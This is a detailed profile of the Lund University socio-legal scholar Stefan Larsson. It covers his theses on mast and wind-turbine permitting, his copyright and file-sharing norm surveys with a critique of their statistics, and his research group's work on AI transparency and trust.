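# Stefan Larsson: from the sociology of law to AI governance at Lund University

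## Legal training, two doctorates and present posts

Stefan Larsson is a Swedish lawyer and social scientist at Lund University who studies how law and society deal with new technology. He is known for his research on file sharing and copyright and, more recently, on artificial intelligence. In his AI research, he looks at how transparent AI systems are to the people they affect and how the European Union's 2024 AI Act is meant to govern them. He has a law degree, but decided as a student that he did not want to practise. He also holds two doctorates, one in sociology of law and one in spatial planning, and leads the university's AI and Society research group.

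Sociology of law, the discipline behind nearly all of his work, is the empirical study of how law works in society, including how legal rules relate to what people do and what they think is right. Someone with ordinary legal training reads statutes and judgments to find out what the law requires. A sociologist of law studies what happens once those rules are in force, which may mean going through permit files, interviewing judges or running a survey. Larsson (2006) wrote in *3G of Sweden*, an early chapter on mobile networks, that whoever wants to know what a law does in practice must "take a look" and gather evidence.

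The sociology of law depends on a distinction between legal and social norms. A legal norm is a rule of conduct laid down in law, while a social norm is one that people feel others around them expect them to follow, whatever the law says. A speed limit is a legal norm, but if everyone on a certain road drives ten kilometres an hour faster and drivers who keep to the limit get impatient looks, that road also has a social norm that conflicts with the legal one. Tanqueray and Larsson (2026), in *Sociology of Law for Human-Robot Interaction*, describe the discipline as a study of both kinds of norm, with attention to where they align and where they conflict.

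In 2006 Larsson used "norm" more loosely than this, for anything that directs human action. He took the idea from Håkan Hydén, a Lund professor who had drawn him into the field. On Hydén's account a norm has three conditions: what people want or value, what they know, and what the system around them makes possible. The scheme helps with cases involving many parties, since a phone company and a municipal planning officer can face the same statute and still act differently because all three conditions differ between them. But if a norm is "the inherent entity that is expressed in the action", one cannot use it to explain the action without separate evidence that the norm exists. Larsson later gathered such evidence in surveys of file sharing, where he asked people directly about the pressure they felt.

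### From law school to the engineering faculty

Larsson (2008) recalls in the preface to *Between Daring and Deliberating*, his first thesis in planning, how he came to write it. He began studying law in Lund in 1999, took his first class in sociology of law in autumn 2003, and graduated in both subjects in 2005, with a master of laws and a master of social science. By then he had written two student theses in sociology of law on communication technology. Early in 2005 Karsten Åström, professor of sociology of law at Lund, phoned him about a dormant project on third-generation (3G) mobile telephony, which Åström shared with Lars Emmelin, a professor at Blekinge Institute of Technology in southern Sweden.

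That call led to the two doctorates. The first plan was for Larsson to take a licentiate, a Swedish research degree below the doctorate, in sociology of law. After a while he and the two professors, who became his supervisors, decided that he should write it in spatial planning at Blekinge instead, so he had to learn planning theory from the beginning. He remained a doctoral student in sociology of law at Lund while he did this. He received the licentiate in 2008.

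In 2011 he earned a doctorate in sociology of law at Lund with *Metaphors and Norms*, a thesis on copyright in a digital society. He also belonged to the Cybernorms group, which studied how norms form as information technology changes, according to Monoskop's *Cybernorms*. He then returned to planning with a second doctoral thesis, on wind power and 3G, which he defended in Karlskrona on 15 September 2014. In the foreword he called copyright "a completely unrelated topic". The subjects do differ, but the approaches are similar, since both theses compare what a law prescribes with what people do under it.

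Between the two defences, Larsson held a postdoctoral post at Lund's Department of Sociology of Law and, according to Monoskop's *Stefan Larsson*, was research director of the Lund University Internet Institute. He later became its director. In Lund University's *Only the beginning of massive global digitalisation*, an interview from about 2015, he complained that faculties and departments "function like islands" and argued that a problem such as online hate crime needs lawyers, engineers and behavioural scientists to work together. The institute was then finishing a handbook on the legal side of open data for public bodies that wanted to give wider access to their data.

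Larsson was already turning to AI by the summer of 2018, when he spent a month at the International Institute for the Sociology of Law in Oñati, Spain. In *Larsson, Stefan*, a short note on the stay, he wrote that he had been working on the regulation of digital platforms and on self-learning systems, particularly on fairness, accountability and the need to explain what such systems do. He wanted to apply to algorithms the contrast that the American jurist Roscoe Pound drew between the law in books and the law in practice.

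Larsson moved to his present department, Technology and Society at LTH, Lund's engineering faculty, in the same years, though the exact date is uncertain. The biographical note to his *datafication and consumer trust*, which mentions the autumn of 2016, places him at the Internet Institute. Cairn.info's *Stefan Larsson*, an author page on a French journal platform, lists him at the engineering department beside an article from 2019. The biographical note already lists him as an associate professor, so he probably had that title before he moved, but it does not give the year he received it.

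English-language pages give his rank differently because Swedish academic titles have no settled translation. A *universitetslektor*, usually "senior lecturer", holds a teaching and research post that normally requires a doctorate. *Docent* is a qualification that a faculty awards for research and teaching well beyond the doctorate, and it does not in itself change the holder's post. Swedish universities commonly translate it as "associate professor"; *Francis Lee*, a Södertörn University profile of another scholar, gives both terms side by side. Larsson is therefore both a senior lecturer and an associate professor, but not a full professor, which is a separate rank. *The AI Welfare State* (Lönnqvist, 2025), a news item from LTH, gives his title as "Assistant Professor" in the picture caption and "Associate Professor" in the text. The caption looks like a mistake, since "assistant professor"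 usually refers to a more junior post in Sweden.

### How Sweden approved its masts and turbines

Both planning theses deal with a mismatch between national decisions and local ones. The Swedish state decided that the country should have a 3G network and, later, much more wind power. The outcome depended on thousands of separate local decisions, each about one mast or one group of turbines. Larsson complains that nobody fitted the national targets to what the local permit process could deliver.

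The 3G case began with what the industry called a beauty contest, in which the state gave licences to the applicants that promised the most instead of auctioning them. The contest ended in late 2000 with four winners, each of which undertook to build a network reaching 8,860,000 people within three years. In 2008 Larsson describes this as more than 99.98 percent of "the populated areas", while the figure in the 2006 chapter is 99.98 percent of the population. The second must be the licence requirement, since 8.86 million was nearly everyone living in Sweden. The populated areas made up about a quarter of the country's land, but covering them took several thousand masts.

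Under the Planning and Building Act, an operator normally needed a municipal building permit to put up a mast. Sweden has 290 municipalities, and each has a monopoly on planning within its borders. The operator might also have to consult the county administrative board, the state's regional authority, about the mast's effects on nature and the landscape. Officials called this a "12:6 consultation", after the chapter and section of the Environmental Code that required it. People legally recognised as concerned parties could take part in a permit case and appeal the decision. No national body assessed the environmental effects of the whole network, so municipalities had to do most of this assessment through the permits they granted for individual masts.

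When the deadline passed at the end of 2003, the operators' coverage was between 66 and 74 percent of what they had promised, and only three of the four were still building. The first to report full coverage did so on 1 December 2006, almost three years late, and the other two followed by 1 June 2007. The Post and Telecommunications Agency, which supervised the licences, could have imposed considerable fines. The operators avoided them partly because the delays were blamed on slow municipal permits, an obstacle that "could not have been foreseen".

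Larsson checked that excuse against the permit records. Two master's students at Blekinge, Lovisa Bjarting and Lars Nilsson, had collected data on how municipalities handled mast applications, and he traced the cases over time, looking more closely at the county of Blekinge. He concluded that slow permits could not explain the lack of coverage in some parts of Sweden, though they may have caused delays elsewhere. This weakens the excuse as a general explanation. It is also a good example of what the socio-legal method is for, since the agency had accepted an account of how the law was working that the records did not support everywhere.

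He was equally sceptical of the official language about competition. The early slogan was that market forces should rule. By March 2003 the responsible minister wanted stronger powers for the agency to step in where "free competition is not working", because the operators were not sharing masts. A law that summer let the agency compel them to share in certain cases. By the end of 2004 operators had made eleven applications under it. They settled nine among themselves, and the agency dismissed the other two. In March 2006 the government proposed wider powers. Larsson argued that the market had never been free, because the requirement for near-total coverage in three years had largely stopped it from working. This seems right, at least as a reading of the licence terms, because companies guided by profit alone would hardly have built several competing networks in thinly populated areas.

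### Fear of radiation, and whose knowledge counts

Many residents most wanted to talk about electromagnetic radiation from the masts. Swedish environmental law contains a precautionary principle, under which a risk of harm can be reason enough to require protective measures before anyone has proved the harm. Larsson found that the permit process nevertheless excluded discussion of radiation. Residents could take part in the building permit case or the consultation as concerned parties, but the law defined radiation as "not relevant" to either.

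The courts were less settled than this suggests. The municipality of Landskrona had ordered an operator, Svenska UMTS-nät, to map where its masts would stand. On 13 September 2004 the Environmental Court in Växjö sided with the operator, ruling that radio masts could not count as an activity causing damage or detriment to the environment. The Environmental Court of Appeal overturned that decision on 12 October 2005. The dispute was about a duty to hand over information, so the reversal did not give neighbours a right to stop a mast on grounds of radiation, but it did cast doubt on the view that the matter lay wholly outside environmental law. Larsson asked a socio-legal question: "When does the fact of what people fear become a legal concern?" One can ask that without believing that the masts are dangerous, and the answer matters to a municipality either way because it has to deal with the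 fear.

Larsson (2014) extended the question to wind power in *Law and Spatial Planning*, which brought together five articles on masts and wind turbines. The material included a large set of mast permits, a sample of wind permit cases, appealed cases of both kinds, and interviews with judges and the regional officials who assess turbines. Wind turbines fell under the same two laws as masts, and until 2009 a wind project needed approval under both. A reform that year gave more weight to the county-level environmental review to make the process more efficient.

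Larsson judged the drive for efficiency, in both wind power and 3G, "largely counterproductive". He explained that lawmakers had assumed a law designed for efficiency would produce efficient practice, without studying how the existing process worked. His earlier pilot study of the wind reform had found that the evidence behind such changes was often anecdotal. He also found that the levels of government informed each other poorly. Assessments of particular sites did not consider national goals for renewable energy, and what happened at those sites did not influence the goals.

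The finding most relevant to his later work is that expert knowledge overrode lay knowledge in permit appeals, and the people appealing adapted to this, which Larsson calls a "legal-rhetorical adaptation". A resident may object to a turbine because it spoils a view or because the decision seems unfair, but courts give such reasons little weight, so the resident learns to argue about noise levels instead. Larsson opens the thesis with a symposium on turbine noise in Lund in March 2011, where a scientific tone prevailed although many of those present had come because they lived near turbines and were worried or angry. He observed that the usual tactic was to look for reports on the hazards of noise and use them to keep turbines away from one's home. Noise measurements cannot settle who should decide about a landscape.

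There are two reasons for caution. First, appealed cases are a selection in which legal and technical language is likely to be strongest; a municipality that listened to its residents and moved a mast would leave no appeal to study. The building permits broaden the evidence, but the claim about rhetoric is about courts. Second, expert dominance may have advantages, since a court that decides on measurable harm treats like cases alike and gives reasons that others can check. Larsson's findings describe how the process sorts knowledge, but they do not settle how it should. He saw this difficulty, at least for appeals, and asked whether the many chances to complain are a basic feature of a legally secure system or a sign of a badly designed one.

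### Present posts

As of September 2026, Lund University lists Larsson as senior lecturer and associate professor in Technology and Social Change. He leads the AI and Society group and is its main contact. The group studies trust and transparency in AI from social, legal and governance perspectives.

His largest current social science commitment is The AI Welfare State, a research cluster on how automation and AI are changing the Swedish public sector. He leads it with Anne Kaun, professor of media and communication studies at Södertörn University, and Malin Rönnblom, professor of political science at Karlstad University. Its funding, SEK 25.7 million over five years from 1 September 2025, comes from the humanities and society branch of the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Programme, a national research programme that funded five such clusters. Researchers from seven universities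 share the money, and Södertörn coordinates the cluster. Lönnqvist reports that the researchers will study who governs the introduction of these technologies, by what means and under which legal rules. They will work mainly at national agencies, using interviews, mapping and observation, methods similar to those Larsson once used to study masts.

A second project, REGULAIRE, is an EU-funded doctoral network led by the Technical University of Munich. Lönnqvist (2026), in *MSCA Doctoral Network on Knowledge and Practices for AI Governance Awarded*, announced in April that Larsson's group had won a place in it. The EU approved 141 of 1,616 applications. The network will train 15 doctoral candidates, one of them at LTH, and each will spend part of the time with partners elsewhere in Europe. Its theme is regulatory learning, or how lawmakers and authorities adapt as the technology they govern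 develops. LTH planned to recruit its candidate in the autumn of 2026, to work possibly on the speed of AI development or on how public authorities coordinate their response to it.

Larsson is also one of several project coordinators of AI Lund, Lund University's joint venture for AI research, and takes part in other projects there, the longest of which runs until August 2032. The university also lists him for journalists as an AI expert who can comment on AI in the Scandinavian public sector and in health care, and on how people perceive robots and the interactive avatars made for bereaved families.

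Outside Sweden, he has advised on policy through the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the international society of computer scientists. Its ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee discusses computing policy with the European Commission and other governmental bodies, and has a subcommittee on autonomous systems. Larsson was a member in October 2025, when the subcommittee published *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI* (Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief he co-wrote on AI systems that act with little human oversight.

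## The copyright thesis and the Cybernorms surveys

In *Metaphors and Norms*, Larsson (2011) asks why so many otherwise law-abiding people shared copyrighted music and films online, and why copyright law did not adapt to them. He argues that European copyright law grew stricter but kept its old principles, while the social norms of young people hardly supported it. The words "copy", "theft" and "piracy" describe a digital file as if it were a physical object, which in his view helps keep the law on its old course, at odds with how people behave online.

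Larsson defended the thesis in Lund on 14 October 2011. His supervisors were Håkan Hydén and Måns Svensson, a sociologist of law who had measured the social norms of drivers in his own dissertation three years earlier. The thesis consists of four articles and a long introduction. Larsson wrote the article on European law by himself, the one on metaphors with Hydén, and the two that use survey data with Svensson.

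### A stricter law on an old path

Path dependence is the tendency of law to keep developing along lines set by earlier choices, even after conditions have changed. Larsson traces it through a series of EU measures. A 2001 directive on copyright in the information society allowed only narrow exceptions to the owner's rights and protected the technical locks that owners put on their works. IPRED, the directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, followed in 2004. It lets a copyright owner with reasonable evidence ask a court for the identity behind an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The Swedish law based on it, also called IPRED, took effect on 1 April 2009.

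Two years after IPRED, the EU adopted a directive that required internet and telephone companies to store traffic data to help fight serious crime. Work on it had begun after the Madrid bombings of March 2004. Larsson feared that copyright owners would also benefit from the data, though in 2011 it was still unclear whether Swedish law would allow this. He describes copyright as "colonising" other areas of law in this way and reducing the privacy of people who have never shared a file.

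He gives two reasons why such a path is hard to leave. People stop noticing that a basic legal idea is a metaphor, and then struggle to imagine a solution outside it. Industries also build their pricing, contracts and royalty societies around the idea, and defend it.

The account fits the core of copyright better than its enforcement, where the law changed a good deal. A rival explanation is that the entertainment industry lobbied for stricter rules and got them. Larsson does not deny this, but he writes that his methods did not focus on lobbying, and he leaves the forces behind the directives to later research. A better description of digital media might help if lawmakers were mainly stuck in an old idea, but it would change little if they were mainly giving an organised industry what it wanted.

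### What the word "copy" carries over

For the third step, Larsson borrows the idea of conceptual metaphor from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. They define it as a pattern of thought in which people understand one thing as another. In their view, people say that a relationship has "reached a crossroads" or "hit a dead end" because they think of love as a journey. Larsson looks for similar patterns in law.

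The word "copy" once meant a printed book, a cassette or a vinyl record. Each one cost money to make, so it was sensible to give the author control over how many were made. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty since 1886, gives authors the exclusive right to authorise reproduction, and later treaties and directives repeat the principle. The word later came to cover MP3 files as well. Larsson calls it a "skeumorph" (more often spelled "skeuomorph"), meaning a term that is carried over from an old technology to a new one and keeps its old associations.

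Those associations no longer fit. A computer can hardly show or send anything without copying it, and one more copy costs next to nothing. Swedish law let people make a few copies for private use, but making three thousand copies online takes barely more effort than making three. Counting copies gives an even stranger result when calculating damages. In the first court case against The Pirate Bay, a Swedish site that helped people find and exchange files, the damages included a fixed value for each copy. Larsson applied that model to a similar site and got damages of about 50 billion euros.

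The word "theft" has a related problem, because under the Swedish Penal Code taking something is theft only if the owner suffers a loss. Someone who copies a song leaves the original where it was, though the owner may lose a customer. "Piracy" used to mean making and selling counterfeits in large numbers, but the industry stretched it to cover almost any unauthorised copying. Neither word comes from copyright law. Larsson argues that they still sound apt because, like "copy", they rest on the idea of a song as an object with an owner, which people can easily imagine someone stealing.

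The history of "piracy" also counts against a strong version of this theory. Swedish activists proudly adopted the word and founded a Pirate Party, which won more than 7 percent of the Swedish vote in the 2009 European election. So a metaphor can fail to persuade people of its promoters' view. Another difficulty is that the Swedish word for copyright, *upphovsrätt*, means "originator's right" and doesn't contain the word "copy", yet Swedish law followed the same path as the rest of Europe. Larsson can reply that the second section of the Swedish act does refer to making copies, but that reply relies more on the legal rule than on the everyday word.

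A harder objection is that one can defend control over copying without picturing a file as an object. Recording an album costs money even when copies are free, and someone has to pay for it. Larsson treats this argument as another metaphor-laden idea, copyright as a "system of incentives", and cites legal scholars who doubt that stronger protection produces more creative work. They may be right, but that depends on how artists and companies respond to money, which an analysis of metaphors cannot show.

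Larsson chose his metaphors for their importance in the law, without counting how often they occur in a large body of texts. That seems reasonable for "copy", which is plainly central to the treaties. This method gives weaker support to claims about what ordinary people think, and for those claims he relies partly on another researcher's interviews with Swedish file sharers. The surveys in the thesis show how little social pressure young people felt to obey copyright law. Larsson and Svensson did not test whether people who think of files as objects feel more of that pressure, so the explanation by metaphor remains a plausible interpretation. Free films and a small risk of being caught might explain much of the behaviour.

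In 2017 Larsson developed the argument in a book, *Conceptions in the Code*. The thesis mentions only in passing the Austrian jurist Karl Renner, who held that what a legal rule does can change considerably while its wording stays the same. Renner's account of property is central to the book, where Larsson uses it to argue that copyright carries an older form of control over things into digital relations between people. He also analyses the Pirate Bay trial as a dispute over how to conceive of the site. The trial strengthens his case because it shows metaphors being used where a decision depends on them. The book also applies the approach to subjects other than copyright, such as big data.

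### How the Cybernorms group measured a norm

In 2009, Svensson, Larsson and Hydén started the project that became the Cybernorms group, with money from the Knowledge Foundation, a Swedish research funder. Larsson calls the grant "quite unexpected". Marcin de Kaminski, then a doctoral student in the same department, joined them and co-wrote their studies of The Pirate Bay's users.

The group needed a definition of a norm that it could use in a survey, and Hydén's earlier one, which covered whatever directs human action, was too broad. In 2008 he and Svensson proposed that every norm has three essential features. It is an imperative that tells people what to do, a social fact that people reproduce in their behaviour and researchers can observe, and each individual's belief about what others expect. The first feature comes from legal theory, the second from the sociologist Émile Durkheim and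 the third from social psychology. A survey can measure the third directly by asking people what they think others expect of them.

Social norm strength is the group's measure of how much pressure people feel from those around them to follow a rule. Svensson and Larsson (2009), in *Social Norms and Intellectual Property*, set out the calculation in full. They asked about nine kinds of people: mother, father, other close relatives, partner, friends, internet acquaintances, teachers or bosses, neighbours and casual acquaintances. For each, respondents answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

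- How strongly does this person think you should not download copyrighted films and music? The average answer is *n*.
- How much does this person's opinion matter when you decide whether to share files? The average answer is *m*.

The researchers first multiply *n* by *m*/7, so that an opinion counts in full only if respondents care about it as much as the scale allows. For mothers in the first survey, *n* was 2.42 and *m* was 2.97, which gives 1.03. They then average the nine results, giving more weight to the people whose opinions matter more. In one line:

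Social norm strength = Σ(*n* × *m*²) ÷ (7 × Σ*m*)

The first survey gave 0.71. Svensson and Larsson read any value below 1 as no social norm, because the scale is supposed to run from 1 to 7. But the formula's minimum is 0.14, the score if everyone answers 1 to everything, and a group that answers 4 throughout scores only about 2.3, so a low score looks more dramatic than it is. Still, 0.71 is low compared with the 3.76 for keeping to the speed limit, 4.38 for wearing a seat belt and 4.80 for not driving drunk that Svensson had found with the same method.

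A low score indicates little pressure against file sharing, but the questions do not cover pressure in favour of it. Of the 983 respondents who rated their friends, 731 said that their friends did not mind. This is good evidence of indifference, but it does not show that young Swedes had a rival norm that they should share.

### Before and after IPRED

Svensson and Larsson (2012), in *Intellectual Property Law Compliance in Europe*, used this measure to find out whether the new Swedish law changed behaviour, norms or both. They surveyed internet users aged 15 to 25 in January and February 2009 and again that October, about six months after IPRED took effect. The respondents came from a commercial panel of 250,000 people who had agreed to answer online surveys for a small fee. By coincidence, 1,047 people replied each time, a response rate of 74.8 percent for the first survey and 70.9 percent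 for the second. Nobody took part in both, because answering the first survey might have influenced a person's answers to the second.

Larsson included the article in the thesis in the form in which he and Svensson submitted it, with these results:

| | Before IPRED | After IPRED |
|---|---|---|
| Never download copyrighted material | 21.6% | 38.9% |
| Download it daily | 10.6% | 6.4% |
| Think enforcement laws will stop them or others | 28.5% | 38.1% |
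| Think it is wrong to share files simply because it is illegal | 24.0% | 30.1% |
| Social norm strength, all respondents | below 1 | below 1 |
| Social norm strength, those who never share files | 1.04 | 1.32 |

Svensson and Larsson concluded that the law had reduced file sharing through fear of punishment but had not changed social norms. Even people who never shared files reported almost no pressure from others to abstain.

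The fall in file sharing is large and has some outside support. Netnod, which runs Sweden's internet exchange points, reported that traffic dropped by almost 40 percent on the day IPRED took effect. But respondents may also have become less willing to admit to downloading once they thought someone could trace them. In the same months, legal services such as Spotify were offering an alternative, and in April 2009 a court sentenced four men linked to The Pirate Bay to a year in prison each. The surveys had no comparison group from a country without the new law, so their results cannot separate its effect from those of the other changes. IPRED had hardly been used by then, because internet providers were challenging it in court.

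The claim that norms did not change is weaker than it looks, because the value given as "below 1" in both columns rose between the surveys. Putting the published averages for the second survey into the formula gives about 0.91, up from 0.71. Perceived disapproval rose for all nine kinds of people, including from 2.42 to 2.95 for mothers and from 2.28 to 2.82 for fathers.

Svensson and Larsson reported that these changes were not statistically significant, with p-values of 0.135 for perceived disapproval and 0.580 for how much people cared. An ordinary t-test gives both figures if it compares the nine averages from one survey with the nine from the other, as though each survey had nine respondents. Such a test discards information from about a thousand people. With that many answers, a half-point rise for mothers is far too large to be explained by chance in sampling.

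The law may not have caused the rise. The second group of respondents was a year younger on average, 19.9 against 20.9, and younger people may well feel more pressure from their parents. Still, the better reading of the data is that the norm against file sharing was very weak before IPRED and slightly less weak afterwards. The shift in answers to the two opinion questions, which was significant on Svensson and Larsson's own test, supports this reading. They say the shift could mean that the norm would gain acceptance under continued legal pressure.

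Six months is a short time for a norm to change. Svensson and Larsson mention Sweden's ban on parents hitting their children, which went against prevailing opinion when it passed but changed what people thought over time. They therefore asked for a later survey to check the long-term effect. Their finding is sound as a description of 2009, when young Swedes felt little pressure to obey copyright law, but it doesn't show whether enforcement would have created that pressure over ten years.

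### The Research Bay

The group's best-known study surveyed file sharers directly. For 72 hours in April 2011, The Pirate Bay replaced its logo with one reading "The Research Bay", which linked to a questionnaire in English. Larsson, Svensson and colleagues (2012) reported 75,901 respondents in *Law, Norms, Piracy and Online Anonymity*.

*Professionalization, Gender and Anonymity in the Global File Sharing Community* (Svensson, Larsson and De Kaminski, 2013) describes the file sharers surveyed. Men made up 93.8 percent. More than half lived in Europe and over a quarter in North America, and the largest age group, at 43.4 percent, was 18 to 24. They shared films most often, followed by music. Two thirds never uploaded anything new, and only 5.3 percent did so every day or almost every day, so the community depended on a small group for new material.

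Svensson and colleagues estimated that the sample covered about 2 percent of the site's visitors in those three days and called this "more than enough". A sample that large makes random error tiny but does not correct for self-selection, because the visitors who clicked on the logo may differ from the 98 percent who did not. Larsson and colleagues acknowledge that people with little English are also likely to be missing.

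The figure for men shows how much this can matter. In the first Swedish survey, 59 percent of respondents were women. Even if everyone who never downloaded or who skipped the question was a woman, women would still make up about 45 percent of downloaders. The two surveys differ in age range, country and what counts as file sharing, so both results could be correct. But 93.8 percent is the share of men among people who answered on one BitTorrent site, not among file sharers in general.

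The Pirate Bay, the researchers' partner, also stood to gain from research that presented its users as a large and normal community in conflict with an outdated law. It displayed the invitation and supplied the count of front-page views, but the researchers calculated the 2 percent estimate from figures by the web-traffic company Alexa and the survey's own answers. They also hosted the questionnaire themselves, which limited the site's ability to alter the answers. The more likely problem is that loyal users, who knew that the site supported the survey, were more eager to take part and make a point. The group ran further rounds in 2012 and 2014, which helps to show change over time but does not remove the bias if volunteers come through the same site each time.

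Much of the research concerned anonymity. A virtual private network (VPN) makes people harder to trace by sending their traffic through an encrypted connection to another server. Of the 67,473 people who answered a question about such services, 17.8 percent used a VPN or similar service, and another 51.4 percent did not but wanted to be anonymous. Larsson and colleagues argued that stricter enforcement of an unpopular law pushes people to hide. This would also make it harder for police to investigate more serious crimes, since the same tools protect the people who commit them.

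The criminologist Sameer Hinduja found in 2008 that knowing about anonymity did not explain any significant increase in software piracy. Larsson and colleagues replied that even if anonymity does not lead people to share files, illegal file sharing may lead them to seek anonymity. As evidence, they noted that 31 percent of the heaviest uploaders used an anonymity service, compared with 14 percent of those who never uploaded new material.

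Downloading does not show the same pattern. About 18 percent of daily downloaders used a VPN or similar service, compared with 22 percent of those who never downloaded. This fits poorly with the theory, because BitTorrent users upload parts of a file while downloading it, so frequent downloaders run a legal risk too. Technical skill might also explain why the same people upload files and use VPNs. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the uploading or the VPN use came first.

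The Swedish surveys are better suited to that question because they cover the periods before and after a change in the law. Before IPRED, Svensson and Larsson found that 9 percent of young people used an anonymity service, and 61 percent said they would if new laws made it easier to hold them liable. After the law took effect, use of these services rose significantly among the most frequent file sharers. This supports the group's view of the direction of causation, at least for heavy users.

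## The AI and Society group and its research on transparency and trust

As he had with file sharing, Larsson asked which social norms are at work in AI and how well the law fits them. *The Socio-Legal Relevance of Artificial Intelligence* (Larsson, 2019), an article he drafted during his stay in Oñati, is about systems already in everyday use, such as those that rate borrowers, set hotel prices or choose what news people see, rather than the fear of a superintelligence that might turn against humanity. Most of these everyday systems rely on machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

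His main idea is that such a system works like a mirror. It learns from records of human behaviour, so it reproduces people's prejudices and may strengthen them. He cites computer scientists at the University of Virginia, who found that popular image collections showed women in kitchens and men out hunting, and that a system trained on them exaggerated the pattern. He also cites a report by ProPublica journalists that Compas, a program American authorities used to predict reoffending, overestimated the risk for black offenders and underestimated it for white ones. A developer who notices such a pattern has to choose between copying the world as it is and a world people would prefer, and Larsson asks who should make that choice.

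The "mirror" metaphor deserves some suspicion by the standards of Larsson's own work on copyright. A mirror shows whatever is in front of it, but a developer selects the data and decides what the system should predict. Larsson partly allows for this when he asks about the responsibility of "those devising the mirror". In *Norms and adaptive technologies*, his slides for a talk in May, Larsson (2025) also distinguished data that represent society badly from data that represent an unfair society. The distinction is useful because collecting better data solves only the first problem.

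In the article, Larsson also updates a claim by the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who wrote in 1999 that "code is law" because software determines what its users can do. Larsson agrees, but adds that nobody can read a learning system's rules from its code alone, because those rules also depend on the data. That makes it harder to say who is accountable when a self-driving car kills someone or a platform spreads false news.

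In the same year he helped to write a more practical survey of the field. Larsson, Anneroth, Felländer and colleagues (2019), in *Sustainable AI*, took stock of what researchers knew about the ethical, social and legal problems of AI. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, funded the work, and the AI Sustainability Center published it. The six authors mapped earlier reports and studies, analysed publication data, and looked more closely at health care, telecoms and digital platforms. They recommended:

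- a broad focus on how to govern and regulate AI;
- more collaboration between disciplines;
- building trust in AI, which in their view required further study of how transparency relates to accountability.

Few people would oppose any of this. The assessment came from an insider, since Larsson's biographical note from that year lists him as a scientific adviser to the centre. The advice about trust became the starting point of his next project.

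### The consumer trust project and the group around it

The project AI Transparency and Consumer Trust ran from 2020 to 2024. Its question, according to Lund University, was how much consumers need to understand about AI to trust it in a shop, an insurance company's app or a voice assistant at home. The researchers planned to study how authorities and companies govern AI in consumer markets, what consumers know and expect, and how to make systems easier to explain. The Wallenberg programme for the humanities and society funded the project and also funds the AI Welfare State cluster. Two Wallenberg foundations started the programme, which is worth SEK 660 million over ten years.

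The advisory board included the retailers H&M and Coop, the telecoms company Telia, Google, Microsoft, the AI Sustainability Center and the Swedish Consumer Agency. Most of the companies stand to gain if consumers trust AI, and the project description includes a warning about "a risk of AI being underused". The Consumer Agency could represent consumer advocates, who might worry more about people trusting a bad system. The group's published results are less convenient for business than the project description suggests.

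Larsson's co-applicant was Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist at Linköping University who works on machine learning and on how computers represent knowledge. Heintz also sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI and helped write its 2019 guidelines, which he and Larsson have studied. The guidelines made transparency one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

In May 2025 the AI and Society group had six members besides Larsson: Kashyap Haresamudram, Charlotte Högberg, Kasia Söderlund, Laetitia Tanqueray, Jim White and Ellinor Blom Lussi. Haresamudram, Högberg and Söderlund defended their doctoral theses in the first half of that year, and Lund University now lists Haresamudram as a former member. According to the university's project list, White worked with Larsson on the risk of discrimination when employers use AI, and Blom Lussi is part of a project on automated decisions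 in the public sector.

The group works on medical questions with Kristina Lång, a radiology researcher at Lund University who is also attached to a mammography unit in Malmö. Its partners in social robotics, the study of robots that interact with people, are Ginevra Castellano and Katie Winkle at Uppsala University. Castellano and Tanqueray joined Larsson in a 2023 project on how people in Sweden and Japan see AI and robots.

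### Why explaining the algorithm is not enough

The group uses "AI transparency" to mean how open an AI system is to the people it concerns, including about how it works, how it is used and who is accountable for it. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, preferred this broad concept to "algorithmic transparency". They also pointed out that transparency was the most common principle in a count of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. It is easier to agree on such a principle when its requirements are left undefined.

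*Four Facets of AI Transparency*, a 2023 chapter by Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, starts from Jenna Burrell's 2016 work on the opacity of algorithms. Burrell traced this opacity to deliberate secrecy, people's lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between the mathematics and human ways of making sense of things. The chapter's four facets are explanation, mediation, literacy and legal trade-off.

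Explainable AI is a branch of computer science that tries to make a system's workings clear. One technique lays a heat map over an image to mark the parts that influenced a prediction. The field has few agreed measures of how good an explanation is. When Kaur and colleagues tested explainable AI tools in 2020, even data scientists trusted the visualizations too much and failed to notice that a model was not working properly. The explanations also tend to differ from those people give each other. Tim Miller reviewed the social science on explanation and found that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and that they settle for one or two causes. For example, a person refused a loan may want to know what would have changed the decision, which a list of probabilities does not tell them.

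Mediation concerns how information reaches people, including the wording and the layout of a screen. The chapter's example is the cookie banner, which was meant to show Europeans what websites do with their data. Several studies found that most consumers do not understand such notices, and that the amount of text leads people to ignore them. Mediation also connects to Larsson's older work on metaphor, since the words chosen for an explanation emphasise some features of a system and hide others. In the 2025 slides, he wrote more sharply that mediation "guides/structures/manipulates".

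Literacy is what the audience needs to know to use the information. A patient, an auditor and a legislator need different knowledge, so a system can be transparent to one of them and opaque to the others. Larsson and colleagues see a danger in relying on literacy, because a policy that expects people to educate themselves about every system they meet moves the work of scrutiny from companies and authorities to individuals. This already happens with online consent, where people click "agree" to terms they have not understood and the company can point to their consent.

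The legal trade-off arises because secrecy can be legitimate. Companies have trade secrets, training data may contain personal information, and an agency that published exactly how it detects welfare fraud would help fraudsters. Secrecy can also hide discrimination. In the Dutch case about SyRI, a welfare fraud detection system, the court invoked the right to private life. One compromise is to let an authority inspect a system in confidence, which the legal scholar Frank Pasquale calls "qualified transparency".

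The scheme works well as a checklist. It explains how a company can publish a great deal and still leave its customers understanding no more than before. It is less useful when the facets conflict, for instance when simplifying an explanation makes it easier to understand but less accurate.

Most of the seven aspects of transparency that Larsson listed in 2019 fit into the four facets, but two have no clear place there: the long chains of companies that trade personal data, and the fact that personalised services show each user something different. He cited researchers who built a tool to study online advertising and found that offers of well-paid jobs went more often to men than to women. No woman could have discovered this from her own screen, however well the company explained her advertisements to her. Detecting it requires comparing many users, which is why Larsson argued that supervisory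 authorities need better methods.

The group has not settled on one way to classify AI transparency. In *Three Levels of AI Transparency* (2023), Haresamudram, Larsson and Heintz divided it into the algorithm, the user's interaction with it, and society at large. They argued that all three matter for building trust in AI.

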